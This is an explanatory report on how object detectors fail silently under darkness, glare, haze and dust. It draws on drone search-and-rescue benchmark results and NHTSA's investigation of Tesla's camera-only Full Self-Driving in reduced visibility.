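# Silent failure of image detectors when lighting and contrast change, and whether preprocessing cures it

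## What an image detector reports and what makes a failure silent

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each around one object, with a class such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Modern detectors are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the output matches the correct boxes people have drawn on a set of photographs. Rescue teams run detectors on drone footage, carmakers use them to find pedestrians, and hospitals use related models on scans and tissue slides.

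A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it receives in use. The shift is photometric if the scene is the same and only its brightness, contrast, colour or noise differs. Dusk, glare and haze all produce photometric shifts, and under them a detector can stop finding objects while its output looks the same as for an empty scene. An error like this, which nothing in the system's output distinguishes from correct operation, is a silent failure. The obvious remedy is preprocessing, or changing the image before the model receives it, for instance by brightening it or stretching its contrast. Whether this helps depends on how the change in light affected the pixels and on how the detector turns pixels into a list of objects.

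### From pixels to a list of boxes

An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The early layers of the network turn the grid into features, which are numbers that respond to local patterns such as edges and textures. Later layers combine these into responses to larger shapes, such as a head above shoulders. From the features the network computes candidate boxes, far more of them than there are objects, and gives each a class and a score. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, write the result for an image x as

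f(x) = {(b_i, c_i, s_i)}, i = 1, …, N(x)

where b is a box, c its class, s its score and N(x) the number of detections. N(x) depends on the image, and zero is a perfectly valid value.

Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main families. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them, one-stage detectors such as the YOLO series predict boxes and classes densely across the image in a single pass, and transformer detectors such as DETR predict the whole set of boxes at once. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that no later stage can recover an object for which the network never produced a candidate, and this limit applies to all three families.

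Two filters then shorten the list. The threshold discards every candidate whose score is too low. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and dropping any other box that overlaps it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 40 by 80 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 2,400 pixels and cover 4,000, so their IoU is 0.6. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step, according to Jocher and colleagues, while some newer ones learn to output one box per object.

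This example uses a photograph of one person standing near a bush, a threshold of 0.30 and a merging limit of 0.5 IoU. The scores below are illustrative and come from a toy network in which halving the contrast halves one term of a sum but leaves an offset in the same sum unchanged.

| Candidate | IoU with box A | Score in daylight | Score at half the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the person | – | 0.88 | 0.27 |
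| B, on the person, slightly shifted | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| C, on the person, too tall | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| D, on the bush | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

In daylight the threshold removes D, merging removes B and C, and the final list holds one person with a score of 0.88. At half the contrast the threshold removes all four boxes, so the final list is empty, as it would be for a photograph of the bush alone. The highest-scoring box is still on the person, and its score is 0.03 below the threshold, but the user never receives that score.

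### Recall, precision and mAP

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of reported detections that are real objects. Suppose a test set contains 10 people and the detector reports 8 boxes, of which 6 match a person with an IoU of at least 0.5, the usual test of a correct box. Recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and precision is 6/8, or 0.75. If the detector reports nothing, recall is 0 and precision is undefined, because it would be 0/0. An operator who checks only the boxes on the screen will then see no mistakes, even though the detector missed all 10 people.

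Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall, so any choice is a compromise. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark of person detectors for search drones, used the threshold that gave each detector the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on clean images. It then kept that threshold fixed, because a deployed system commits to one before a mission. The chosen values ranged from 0.30 to 0.99, so a score means little outside the model that produced it. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) arrived at about 0.26 for a small YOLO model. At that threshold, the person in the example would barely have stayed on the list. The paper also emphasizes that a fixed threshold yields different recall and precision once the images change.

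Mean average precision (mAP) summarises quality over all thresholds. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the procedure used by the COCO benchmark, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. The evaluator ranks all detections of a class by score, matches them to real objects, plots precision against recall while moving down the ranking, and averages the precision over evenly spaced levels of recall. Suppose there are two real people and three detections, which in order of score are correct, false and correct. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 2/3 from there to a recall of 1, so the average is about 0.83. mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes and, in the COCO version, over several IoU limits too.

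mAP depends on the ranking of detections and not on the size of their scores, so comparing it with recall distinguishes two kinds of miss. In the half-contrast photograph, recall is 0 at the threshold of 0.30, but box A still ranks above the bush, so the average precision for that image is still 1 and a lower threshold would recover the person. If mAP collapses along with recall, no threshold will recover the missed detections. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mAP and recall together for this reason.

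### Why calibration does not cover missed objects

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a detector reports 100 boxes with a score of 0.8 and 80 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that score. Calibration covers only the boxes a detector reports, so even a well-calibrated detector's scores give no warning of objects it misses.

A classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, attaches a confidence to every example. A detector gives no confidence to an object it misses, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) observes, and an empty image has no definite number of non-objects. Researchers therefore usually compare a detector's scores with its precision. Suppose the 100 boxes above come from a scene with 100 people, 80 of whom the detector found. If the scene had held 1,000 people and the detector had returned the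 same 100 boxes, 80 of them correct, recall would have been 0.08 instead of 0.80, but the calibration error would still have been zero.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, tested this directly. They took the output of a YOLOv5 detector on COCO and added artificial misses, step by step, until the additions equalled the original tally of hits, false alarms and misses. The usual error measure did not respond. They call a detector "locally" calibrated if the scores of its reported boxes are right, and "globally" calibrated if the score is right everywhere in the image, including the places where it is zero. One of their global measures adds up squared errors and charges a full point for each miss:

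QGC = Σ (p − 1)² over correct boxes + Σ p² over false boxes + number of misses

where p is the score and lower is better. For the scene with 100 people it comes to 3.2 + 12.8 + 20 = 36. For the scene with 1,000 it comes to 936. The measure sees the problem that local calibration leaves out, but someone has to label the images before anyone can count the misses. It is a tool for the test bench and gives no warning in the field.

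### Missing boxes, confident errors and alarms

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2021) uses "silent failure" to describe a drop in the accuracy of a self-driving vehicle's object detector without any notification. The failure can be a missed detection, as with the person at half contrast, or a confident wrong answer, such as a patch of glare labelled "car" with a score of 0.9 or a diseased tissue sample labelled healthy. Classifiers are prone to confident errors because they normally cannot return an empty list. The probability of the top class is the number most often used to predict such errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) finds that it has a structural blind spot, because the features inside the network can change in directions that leave this probability almost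 unchanged.

For a person watching the screen, a missed object is worse than a false detection. The viewer can see a box around a patch of glare and reject it, but a missing box gives them no reason to look anywhere in particular. If the output goes straight to another program, such as a braking controller, no viewer can reject the false box before the program uses it.

A failure is signalled when the system gives notice of it, for example when the camera reports a blocked lens, the model abstains, or an alarm prompts the driver to take over. Recognising an unusual image is not quite enough to signal failure, because a detector can also miss people in images that resemble its training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore treats determining whether the detector has missed a person as a separate task.

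The engineering term "fail-silent" means nearly the opposite of silent failure. A fail-silent component deliberately stops all output when it fails, so that it cannot pass on wrong values and the rest of the system can detect that its messages have stopped. A detector in the dark keeps sending a well-formed but empty list for every frame, on time.

### What a change of light does to the pixels

Everyday speech uses "dark" and "washed out" loosely, and the differences matter for what a correction can do. Brightness is the general level of the pixel values, and contrast is their spread. A common measure of spread is root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel intensities on a scale from 0 to 1:

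C_RMS = √[ (1/MN) · Σ (I_ij − Ī)² ]

for an image of M by N pixels, where I_ij is the intensity of one pixel and Ī the mean of them all.

Exposure is the amount of light the sensor collects. Photographers measure it in stops. Each stop halves or doubles the light, so a loss that leaves a fraction g of the light is −log₂ g stops. The three low-light levels of Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045 of the light, which are losses of 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. Haze dims the light from the scene and adds scattered light. The standard model is I = Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the clear scene, t is the share of its light that gets through and A is the colour of the haze. Clipping happens at the ends of the scale. For example, any value above the sensor's maximum is recorded as the maximum.

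Four pixels are enough to compare these changes. Their values are proportional to light, so one stop less light halves them. Image files normally store values on a compressed scale, where the same change lowers them by about a quarter.

| Change | Pixel values | Mean | RMS contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Brightness raised by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.224 |
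| Contrast halved | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.112 |
| One stop less exposure | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.112 |
| Haze, t = 0.5 and A = 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.112 |
| One stop more exposure, clipped | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.245 |

Three different causes give the same RMS contrast of 0.112, and clipping raises RMS contrast even though it erases the difference between two pixels. So RMS contrast describes an image but doesn't predict how well a detector will perform on it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust with almost the same RMS contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of the people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

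Noise is random variation that the scene did not cause. One kind, shot noise, occurs because light arrives as separate photons. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average varies by about 10, the square root of 100, from one exposure to the next. With 4.47 stops less light, it collects 4.5 photons on average and varies by about 2.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to about 2. The sensor's electronics add read noise, which does not shrink as the light dims and is therefore larger relative to the signal in dark images.

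### Mismatch and information loss

A detector can lose accuracy through mismatch, when the images look unlike its training images but still contain everything needed to recognise the object, or through information loss, when noise, clipping or rounding has destroyed what was needed. The halved contrast in the table is pure mismatch, because doubling each pixel's distance from the mean restores the original values and the original score of 0.88. The clipped pixels can't be restored, because both are now 1.0 and no stretching can recover which was brighter. Multiplying the noisy pixel's 4.5 photons by 22 brings the level back to about 100, but it also multiplies the variation by 22, to about 47, compared with 10 originally.

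Information theory states the limit in general form. If y is the true class, x the image and z the image after any processing, then the data processing inequality says

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, spell out the consequence that an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, can never gain from preprocessing. Real models are not ideal. For a model that is already trained and then meets shifted images, they regard it as trivial that processing which narrows the gap to the training data should help. They also prove, for a simplified two-class problem without any shift, that some processing helps whenever the training set is finite. The inequality therefore puts a ceiling on preprocessing and is no argument against it.

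Real dusk images usually have both problems, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to a failure. If another detector finds the person in the same pixels, the information was there. But if every detector fails, the information may be gone, or the detectors may all share the same gap in their training.

A correction placed in front of a frozen detector, one whose weights stay as they were after training, may repair mismatch, restore information, or do neither. Strictly, restoring information requires a new measurement, such as a longer exposure, a second frame or a different sensor. An enhancement network can add plausible detail learned from other photographs, but that detail is not evidence that somebody is lying in this field. A correction that does neither may still make the picture look better to a human viewer, so the test should be the detector's recall, not the picture's appearance.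 Even if a successful repair raises recall from 0.2 to 0.6, the detector still misses four people in ten without any warning.

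## Drone searches for missing people in low light

Search teams fly drones over open country and run a person detector on the footage, so one operator can review ground that would take a team days to cover on foot. Most published tests of these detectors use photographs taken in calm, clear daylight, but searches also happen at night, in storms and near wildfires. Vinaykumar and Kamasani built AegisBench to measure how these conditions affect detection. They altered two existing sets of aerial photographs to imitate nine disaster conditions, then counted how many people each of three detectors still found.

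### The benchmark and its simulated darkness

HERIDAL contains photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, and its test set has 101 images with 337 people. SARD contains frames from lower-flying drones, in which actors play injured or lost people, and its test set has 862 images with 1,097 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used one detector from each of the three families described earlier: Faster R-CNN (two-stage), YOLOv11 (one-stage) and RT-DETR (a transformer). They trained each detector and chose its threshold on unaltered images. The test conditions are glare on water, muddy water, flooding, smoke, firelight, rain, motion blur, low light and dust, each at three severities. With the clean images, this makes 28 conditions, or 168 results across three detectors and two datasets.

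The low-light simulation starts by undoing the compressed brightness scale of the image file, which gives values roughly proportional to light. It then multiplies them by the share of light that is left, shifts the colours slightly towards blue, adds shot noise and read noise, and compresses the result again. Without the colour shift, a stored value x becomes

y = (g · x^2.2 + n)^(1/2.2)

where g is the share of light left and n is the noise. At the highest severity g is 0.045, and a white surface ends up as a dark grey of about 0.24.

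The noise matters as much as the dimming. Suppose a person has a stored value of 0.6 and the ground behind them has a value of 0.4. On a scale proportional to light, the two differ by 0.19 before the simulation. The table compares the difference that remains afterward with the read noise in a single pixel, ignoring shot noise.

| Severity | Share of light left | Loss in stops | Read noise | Difference divided by read noise |
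|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.010 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.94 | 0.018 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 4.47 | 0.028 | 0.3 |

From severity 1 to severity 3, the light falls by a factor of about 7, but the ratio in the last column falls by a factor of about 20 because the simulation also raises the read noise. The loss in stops therefore understates how much harder the darkest images are.

### Recall falls to zero

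The three detectors found between 74.5% and 89.1% of the people in clean images. With 4.47 stops less light, none of them found anyone in either dataset.

| Dataset and detector | Recall, clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | mAP, clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.785 | 0.537 | 0.176 | 0.010 |
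| HERIDAL, RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL, YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.803 | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SARD, Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.896 | 0.546 | 0.142 | 0.000 |
| SARD, RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.421 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| SARD, YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.928 | 0.247 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

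Most of the drop in recall happens early in the darkening. A loss of 1.6 stops already cuts YOLOv11's recall on SARD by about four fifths, and RT-DETR detects nobody on HERIDAL at that level. The confidence intervals around the zero recalls have no width because resampling a test set with no detections always gives zero. If the misses were independent, 0 out of 1,097 would still be compatible with a true recall of about 0.3%, which is no better than zero for a search team.

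A badly placed threshold explained the result for the person at half contrast, but it can't explain these zeros, because mAP also falls to 0.010 or less for every detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that the detections are absent rather than hidden below the threshold. This slightly overstates their evidence, since mAP also approaches zero when correct boxes exist but rank below many false ones. A detector with one correct box in every hundred, throughout its ranked list, would score about 0.01. In either case, no threshold would give the operator a usable list.

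In milder darkness, the threshold accounts for part of the loss. Precision can't exceed 1, so with a single class mAP can't exceed the recall at the lowest possible threshold. RT-DETR has a recall of 0.260 and an mAP of 0.421 on SARD at severity 1, so it would find at least 42% of the people at some lower threshold, but with more false alarms.

Training a network involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so a single run could be unlucky. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more with different random seeds. Across the three runs, recall ranged from 0.184 to 0.234 at severity 1 and was zero every time at severity 3. This suggests that the collapse was not due to one unlucky run, but a gap of 0.05 between two detectors in mild darkness may well be due to chance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not repeat the training for the other two detectors or any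 of the runs on HERIDAL.

### Empty frames and false alarms

Vinaykumar and Kamasani call the failure silent because the detector's boxes mostly disappear instead of drifting off the person. For each person a detector found in both the clean and the altered image, they measured the overlap between the two boxes. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the average overlap stayed between 0.78 and 0.98 across all conditions, while recall ranged from 0.89 down to zero. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 to 8 to 0 as the severity rose.

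Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue that human oversight fails here because an operator could notice a box drawn beside a person, but a frame with no boxes contains no visible mistake. The main exception is motion blur on HERIDAL, where the overlap for YOLOv11 fell to 0.62 over the 34 detections that remained under the mildest blur.

Unlike darkness, glare on water produces many false boxes. At the highest severity on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false boxes rose from 33 to 655, or from about one per 26 images to about three per four images, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513. An operator who sees repeated boxes on bright water will soon suspect that something is wrong. But the detector also missed 37% of the people in these images, compared with 12% in the clean ones, and, as in the dark, nothing in its output shows where the missed people are.

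### Contrast does not explain the difficulty

The smoke and dust simulations have nearly equal RMS contrast, but dust reduced recall more than smoke did in all 18 combinations of detector, dataset and severity. On SARD at the highest severity, RT-DETR found 32% of the people in smoke and 5% in dust, and Faster R-CNN found 30% and 16%.

The two simulations differ in the colour and patchiness of the haze, and only the dust has a coarse grain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not separate the effects of these differences. The grain adds to the measured contrast, so the scene behind the dust may have less contrast than the near-equal totals suggest.

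The firelight results suggest that a colour cast can make a detector miss people. At its highest severity, the firelight simulation lets through 58% of the light from the scene on average, compared with 25% for smoke, but it adds a strong orange cast. YOLOv11 found only 10% of the people on SARD under firelight and 39% in smoke. Faster R-CNN did better under firelight, finding 41% of the people compared with 30% in smoke. The same change to the pixels can therefore be severe for one network and moderate for another, and a correction that only restores contrast would leave the orange cast in place.

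### Whether the people were still in the image

The zeros could come from information loss or mismatch. Vinaykumar and Kamasani offer three observations that favour mismatch but admit that none is conclusive.

They point out that a loss of 4.47 stops corresponds to a dim dusk, not to darkness. This is weak evidence, because the simulation adds more noise as it dims the image, and in the example above the difference between person and ground was only a third of the noise in one pixel. But most people in both datasets have boxes of about 1,000 to 9,000 pixels. Averaged over 1,000 pixels with independent noise, the same difference would be about ten times the remaining noise, or somewhat less after clipping and rounding. A faint person-shaped smudge could therefore remain even where all texture is gone.

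At severity 1, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while RT-DETR found nobody in the same images. The images clearly contained enough information to detect some of the people, and RT-DETR failed to use it. But this comparison covers only the mildest darkness and doesn't apply to severity 3.

Their best evidence comes from training each SARD-trained detector further on a set that contained every image twice, once clean and once darkened to severity 1 or 2. They left severity 3 out of this training, then chose new thresholds on clean images and reran all 28 conditions.

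| Detector | Recall at severity 3 | mAP at severity 3 | Average change in recall, 24 other conditions | Conditions worse by more than 0.03 | Threshold before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.121 | 0.152 | +0.037 | 0 of 24 | 0.96, 0.65 |
| RT-DETR | 0.059 | 0.134 | −0.043 | 17 of 24 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.188 | 0.368 | −0.019 | 8 of 24 | 0.30, 0.30 |

All three detectors now found some people at a severity they had never seen. YOLOv11's mAP implies that it would find at least 37% of the people at some confidence threshold, so the images still contained enough information to detect at least those people. For the others, both explanations remain open. Neighbouring video frames are near-duplicates, and the experiment grouped related SARD images by only part of the file name, so frames from the same flight may be in both the training and test sets. A detector that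 has trained on a scene has an advantage in recognising it in the dark. This could inflate the clean recall and the recovery, but it can't explain the zeros.

The extra training only partly fixes the problem and has side effects. Even YOLOv11 still silently misses four in five people at severity 3. RT-DETR got worse in most of the other conditions, and its recall on clean images fell by 0.03. Faster R-CNN improved in other conditions, but its threshold fell from 0.96 to 0.65. A lower threshold raises recall by itself, so the gain may not come entirely from better recognition.

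Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not try the simplest correction, brightening the dark images before passing them to the unchanged detectors. They propose a related test that would apply the dimming, the noise and the blue shift separately at the same average brightness. Brightening should recover most of the loss if the dimming alone produced the zeros, but if the noise produced them, brightening would amplify the noise along with the person.

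### Night-time recall in real images

All of these results come from simulated darkness. To check them against real footage, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest images from a test set of VisDrone, a collection of drone footage, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. YOLOv11, trained on SARD and with its threshold unchanged, found 2 of the 759 people in these images. After the extra training on milder darkness, which had raised recall from 0 to 0.188 in the simulation, it found 4.

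The result of 2 out of 759 cannot by itself confirm the simulated zero, because the check has no daytime control. The VisDrone images show cities with artificial light, and their pedestrians differ in size and surroundings from actors lying in a field, so a detector trained on SARD might miss many of them at noon as well. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge this and name a matched daytime test as the first check to add. The labels do favour mismatch over information loss as the explanation for the misses in these images. VisDrone's labels were made for the night photographs, so the 759 people were presumably visible to a human eye, whereas the simulated images inherit their labels from the daylight originals.

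An older study, *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (Tung, Kelleher and colleagues, 2018), has the control that is missing here. It ran a YOLO detector on images taken by fixed public cameras over 24 hours and compared the detector's boxes with hand-drawn ones. At a threshold of 0.3, recall for people was 0.60 by day and 0.06 at night, and for cars it was 0.80 and 0.12. The score for one parked truck fell from 0.80 at 8 pm to 0.64 at 9 pm, and by 10 pm the detector no longer found it. The cameras and backgrounds were the same by day and by night, so lighting is the most likely cause. The failure was only partly silent, because the detector also mistook street lights for headlights and reported cars that were not there. The detector is eight years old and the cameras were not on drones, so the figures are better evidence that detection gets worse at night than of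 how much worse it gets today.

Recent detectors can do much better on lit streets. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors trained on daytime photographs from European cities. The miss rate rose from 14% by day to 20% at night for one and from 15% to 19% for the other. Their measure averages the miss rate over fixed numbers of false alarms per image, which in effect lets each detector use a new threshold at night, so the rise might have been larger with a frozen threshold. Still, a rise of four to six points is far from a collapse, so night alone does not make a detector fail. The outcome also depends on how much light remains, the camera and the training images.

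Other measurements fall between these two. A hand check of 300 frames for *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, showed the same silent failure, with lower recall at night while precision stayed high. On real driving images, Becker and colleagues found that night changed a fixed detector's response to vehicles far more than daytime rain or snow did, and that a new threshold for clear nights raised the F1 score by only 0.014. *Drone Object Detection Using RGB/IR Fusion* (2022) reports considerably better detection from a drone by day than at night, but its day images came from a field station and its night images from a city street. A search over unlit ground is probably closer to the simulation than to a European street, but none of these studies tested this by photographing the same wilderness from a drone by day and by night.

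There is also some reason to doubt the daylight figures. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, describe the search for a missing hiker in Japan. Their detector had a recall of 84% on HERIDAL, but on footage from the search it missed members of the search team and marked rocks and branches as people. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed volunteers from a drone on two afternoons. From 117 metres, the 16 highest-scoring boxes from the best setting of a small YOLO detector included a walking person in red in 92% of frames. For a motionless person in earth tones, filmed from 60 metres, the figure was between 0 and 7.5%. Clothing, pose, height and tree cover all varied between the clips, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But a motionless person in dull clothes is a likely target of a real search,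 so even in good light, a frame with no detections is weak evidence that nobody is there.

### Reporting results by condition

Based on their results, Vinaykumar and Kamasani ask developers to report recall separately for night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain, at the threshold the system will use in flight, because an average over all conditions would hide those where recall falls to zero. They also ask for a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as mAP, and for precision in each condition, since glare also causes false alarms. For rain and blur, a report should state the size of the image and of the people in it. The benchmark scales its blur with the image, so the same severity blurs a HERIDAL photograph over 100 pixels and a SARD frame over 16, and the results for the two datasets differ enormously. Developers should also test any repair under all conditions and on real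 images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's own extra training would have looked far more successful if they had not checked it on VisDrone.

A threshold chosen in one place may also give different results in another. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for their YOLO detector at one location and found 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms at new locations as they intended, without simulating darkness. Recall at the threshold used in flight therefore needs testing at locations that weren't used to choose it.

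Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that search teams not rely mainly on a detector in conditions where its recall is near zero, and that the drone measure the ambient light and warn the crew. Such a warning would be inexpensive and would make this failure visible. It would have to come early, because so much recall is lost in the first 1.6 stops, and a light meter would not detect muddy water or an orange haze.

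Thermal cameras, which record the heat that bodies give off, are a suggested alternative when there is too little visible light. In *HIT-UAV* (2022), a set of thermal drone images, people show up more clearly at night than by day because the ground is cooler. In *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022), a detector for colour images did not work at night, while one that combined colour and thermal images made two to three times as many detections per frame as a thermal detector alone. The drone study with the field station and the city street found that colour worked better than infrared even at night. It attributes this partly to a lack of realistic infrared training images. Thermal detectors can also fail silently. When Venkat and Anjali trained a YOLO detector on the HIT-UAV images and tested it on separate recordings, it found 54.5% of the people.

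## Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare, fog and dust

Vinaykumar and Kamasani want search drones to warn their crews when there is too little light for the detector. Tesla's cars already have a similar warning for poor visibility, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it works. The warning is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises and stays responsible for the car. FSD senses the road only with cameras. NHTSA opened its investigation after cars using FSD crashed in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

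### Perception and degradation detection

The perception layer of FSD finds vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals in the camera images, and the software uses these detections to plan a path. A separate degradation detection system is meant to detect when the images are too poor for this and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

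The driver can still brake for a stopped truck that the perception system misses, provided the car warns early that visibility is poor. If the car also fails to detect the poor visibility, it continues as if the road were empty and the driver gets no warning, as happens to a search drone's operator when the detector misses a target and marks nothing in the frame.

An alert can also come too late to help. Take a car travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph) towards a stationary vehicle, with a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is

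d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 29 · 1.5 + 29²/(2 · 7) ≈ 104 m

so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who is looking elsewhere needs longer.

Tesla's system for detecting degraded camera images seems to be a trained classifier itself. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the size of the training sets for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", how many of the examples show fog, glare or dust, and the cutoff above which each component triggers. If the detector is a trained classifier, it could have the same weakness as the perception system, because a classifier trained on few dusty images may rate a dusty image as good.

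### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The agency's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that Tesla had reported under a federal order on crashes involving driving automation. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

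| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | Failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility | Failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

The last row of the table shows a change in the alleged defect. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it covered any failure to detect or respond to poor visibility. It now concerns the warning to the driver, so a car that fails to find a vehicle in fog does not show the alleged defect if it alerts the driver in good time. Both versions exclude conditions that the car can deal with itself, and NHTSA gives the examples of ordinary rain, for which the car has wipers, and darkness, for which it has headlights. The case is therefore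 more about glare, fog and dust than about the plain darkness of the drone tests.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, with answers due on 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about photon counting, the individual crashes and the design of the alerts. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis. As of early December 2026, the public record contained no answers from Tesla and no sign that the case had led to a recall or been closed. NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months and then either closes the case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's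 *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. That would mean a decision by about September 2027.

Tesla has replied to NHTSA, but public answers are lacking. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, because competitors could learn from them how FSD works. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that a later reply has no public version.

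### Late alerts and missing vehicles

NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in which FSD did not detect that the cameras were impaired or alerted the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

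Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults. The system could in principle raise an alert just because a vehicle disappeared from its list of detected vehicles while still in the lane, but it has no such cue for a vehicle it never detected. NHTSA does not say which fault occurred in each crash. It says the data "raise concerns" about Tesla's degradation detection, both as first deployed and as later updated. Those concerns justify further investigation, but NHTSA has not yet determined that the cars have a defect.

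Tesla started work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

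Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA suspects that the count is too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labels that prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. Silent failures are especially easy to undercount, since a car that does not detect fog will not record it in its log. NHTSA seems to have allowed for this by widening its definition of a relevant crash. The 2024 definition mentioned visibility problems that the car had detected or a consumer had alleged, and the 2026 definition added those that someone identified afterwards. The agency has also asked for miles driven by month and driving mode, but not by weather, so even full answers may not yield a crash rate for fog or glare.

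The public record doesn't show which part of the system failed in any one crash. Several faults would look the same from outside the car, but different evidence would reveal each of them:

| Possible fault | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The sensor did not capture the vehicle ahead | Sensor data in which the vehicle cannot be made out |
| Perception missed it | A vehicle that is visible in the video but has no box |
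| Degradation detection did not react | No internal alert, or one only just before the crash |
| The car did not pass the alert on | An internal alert with nothing on the driver's display |
| The driver did not respond | A displayed alert with enough time to brake |

NHTSA has asked for most of this evidence. It wants video with and without the system's annotations, the time between the last alert and the crash, and separate counts of alerts the driver could see or hear and alerts internal to the system.

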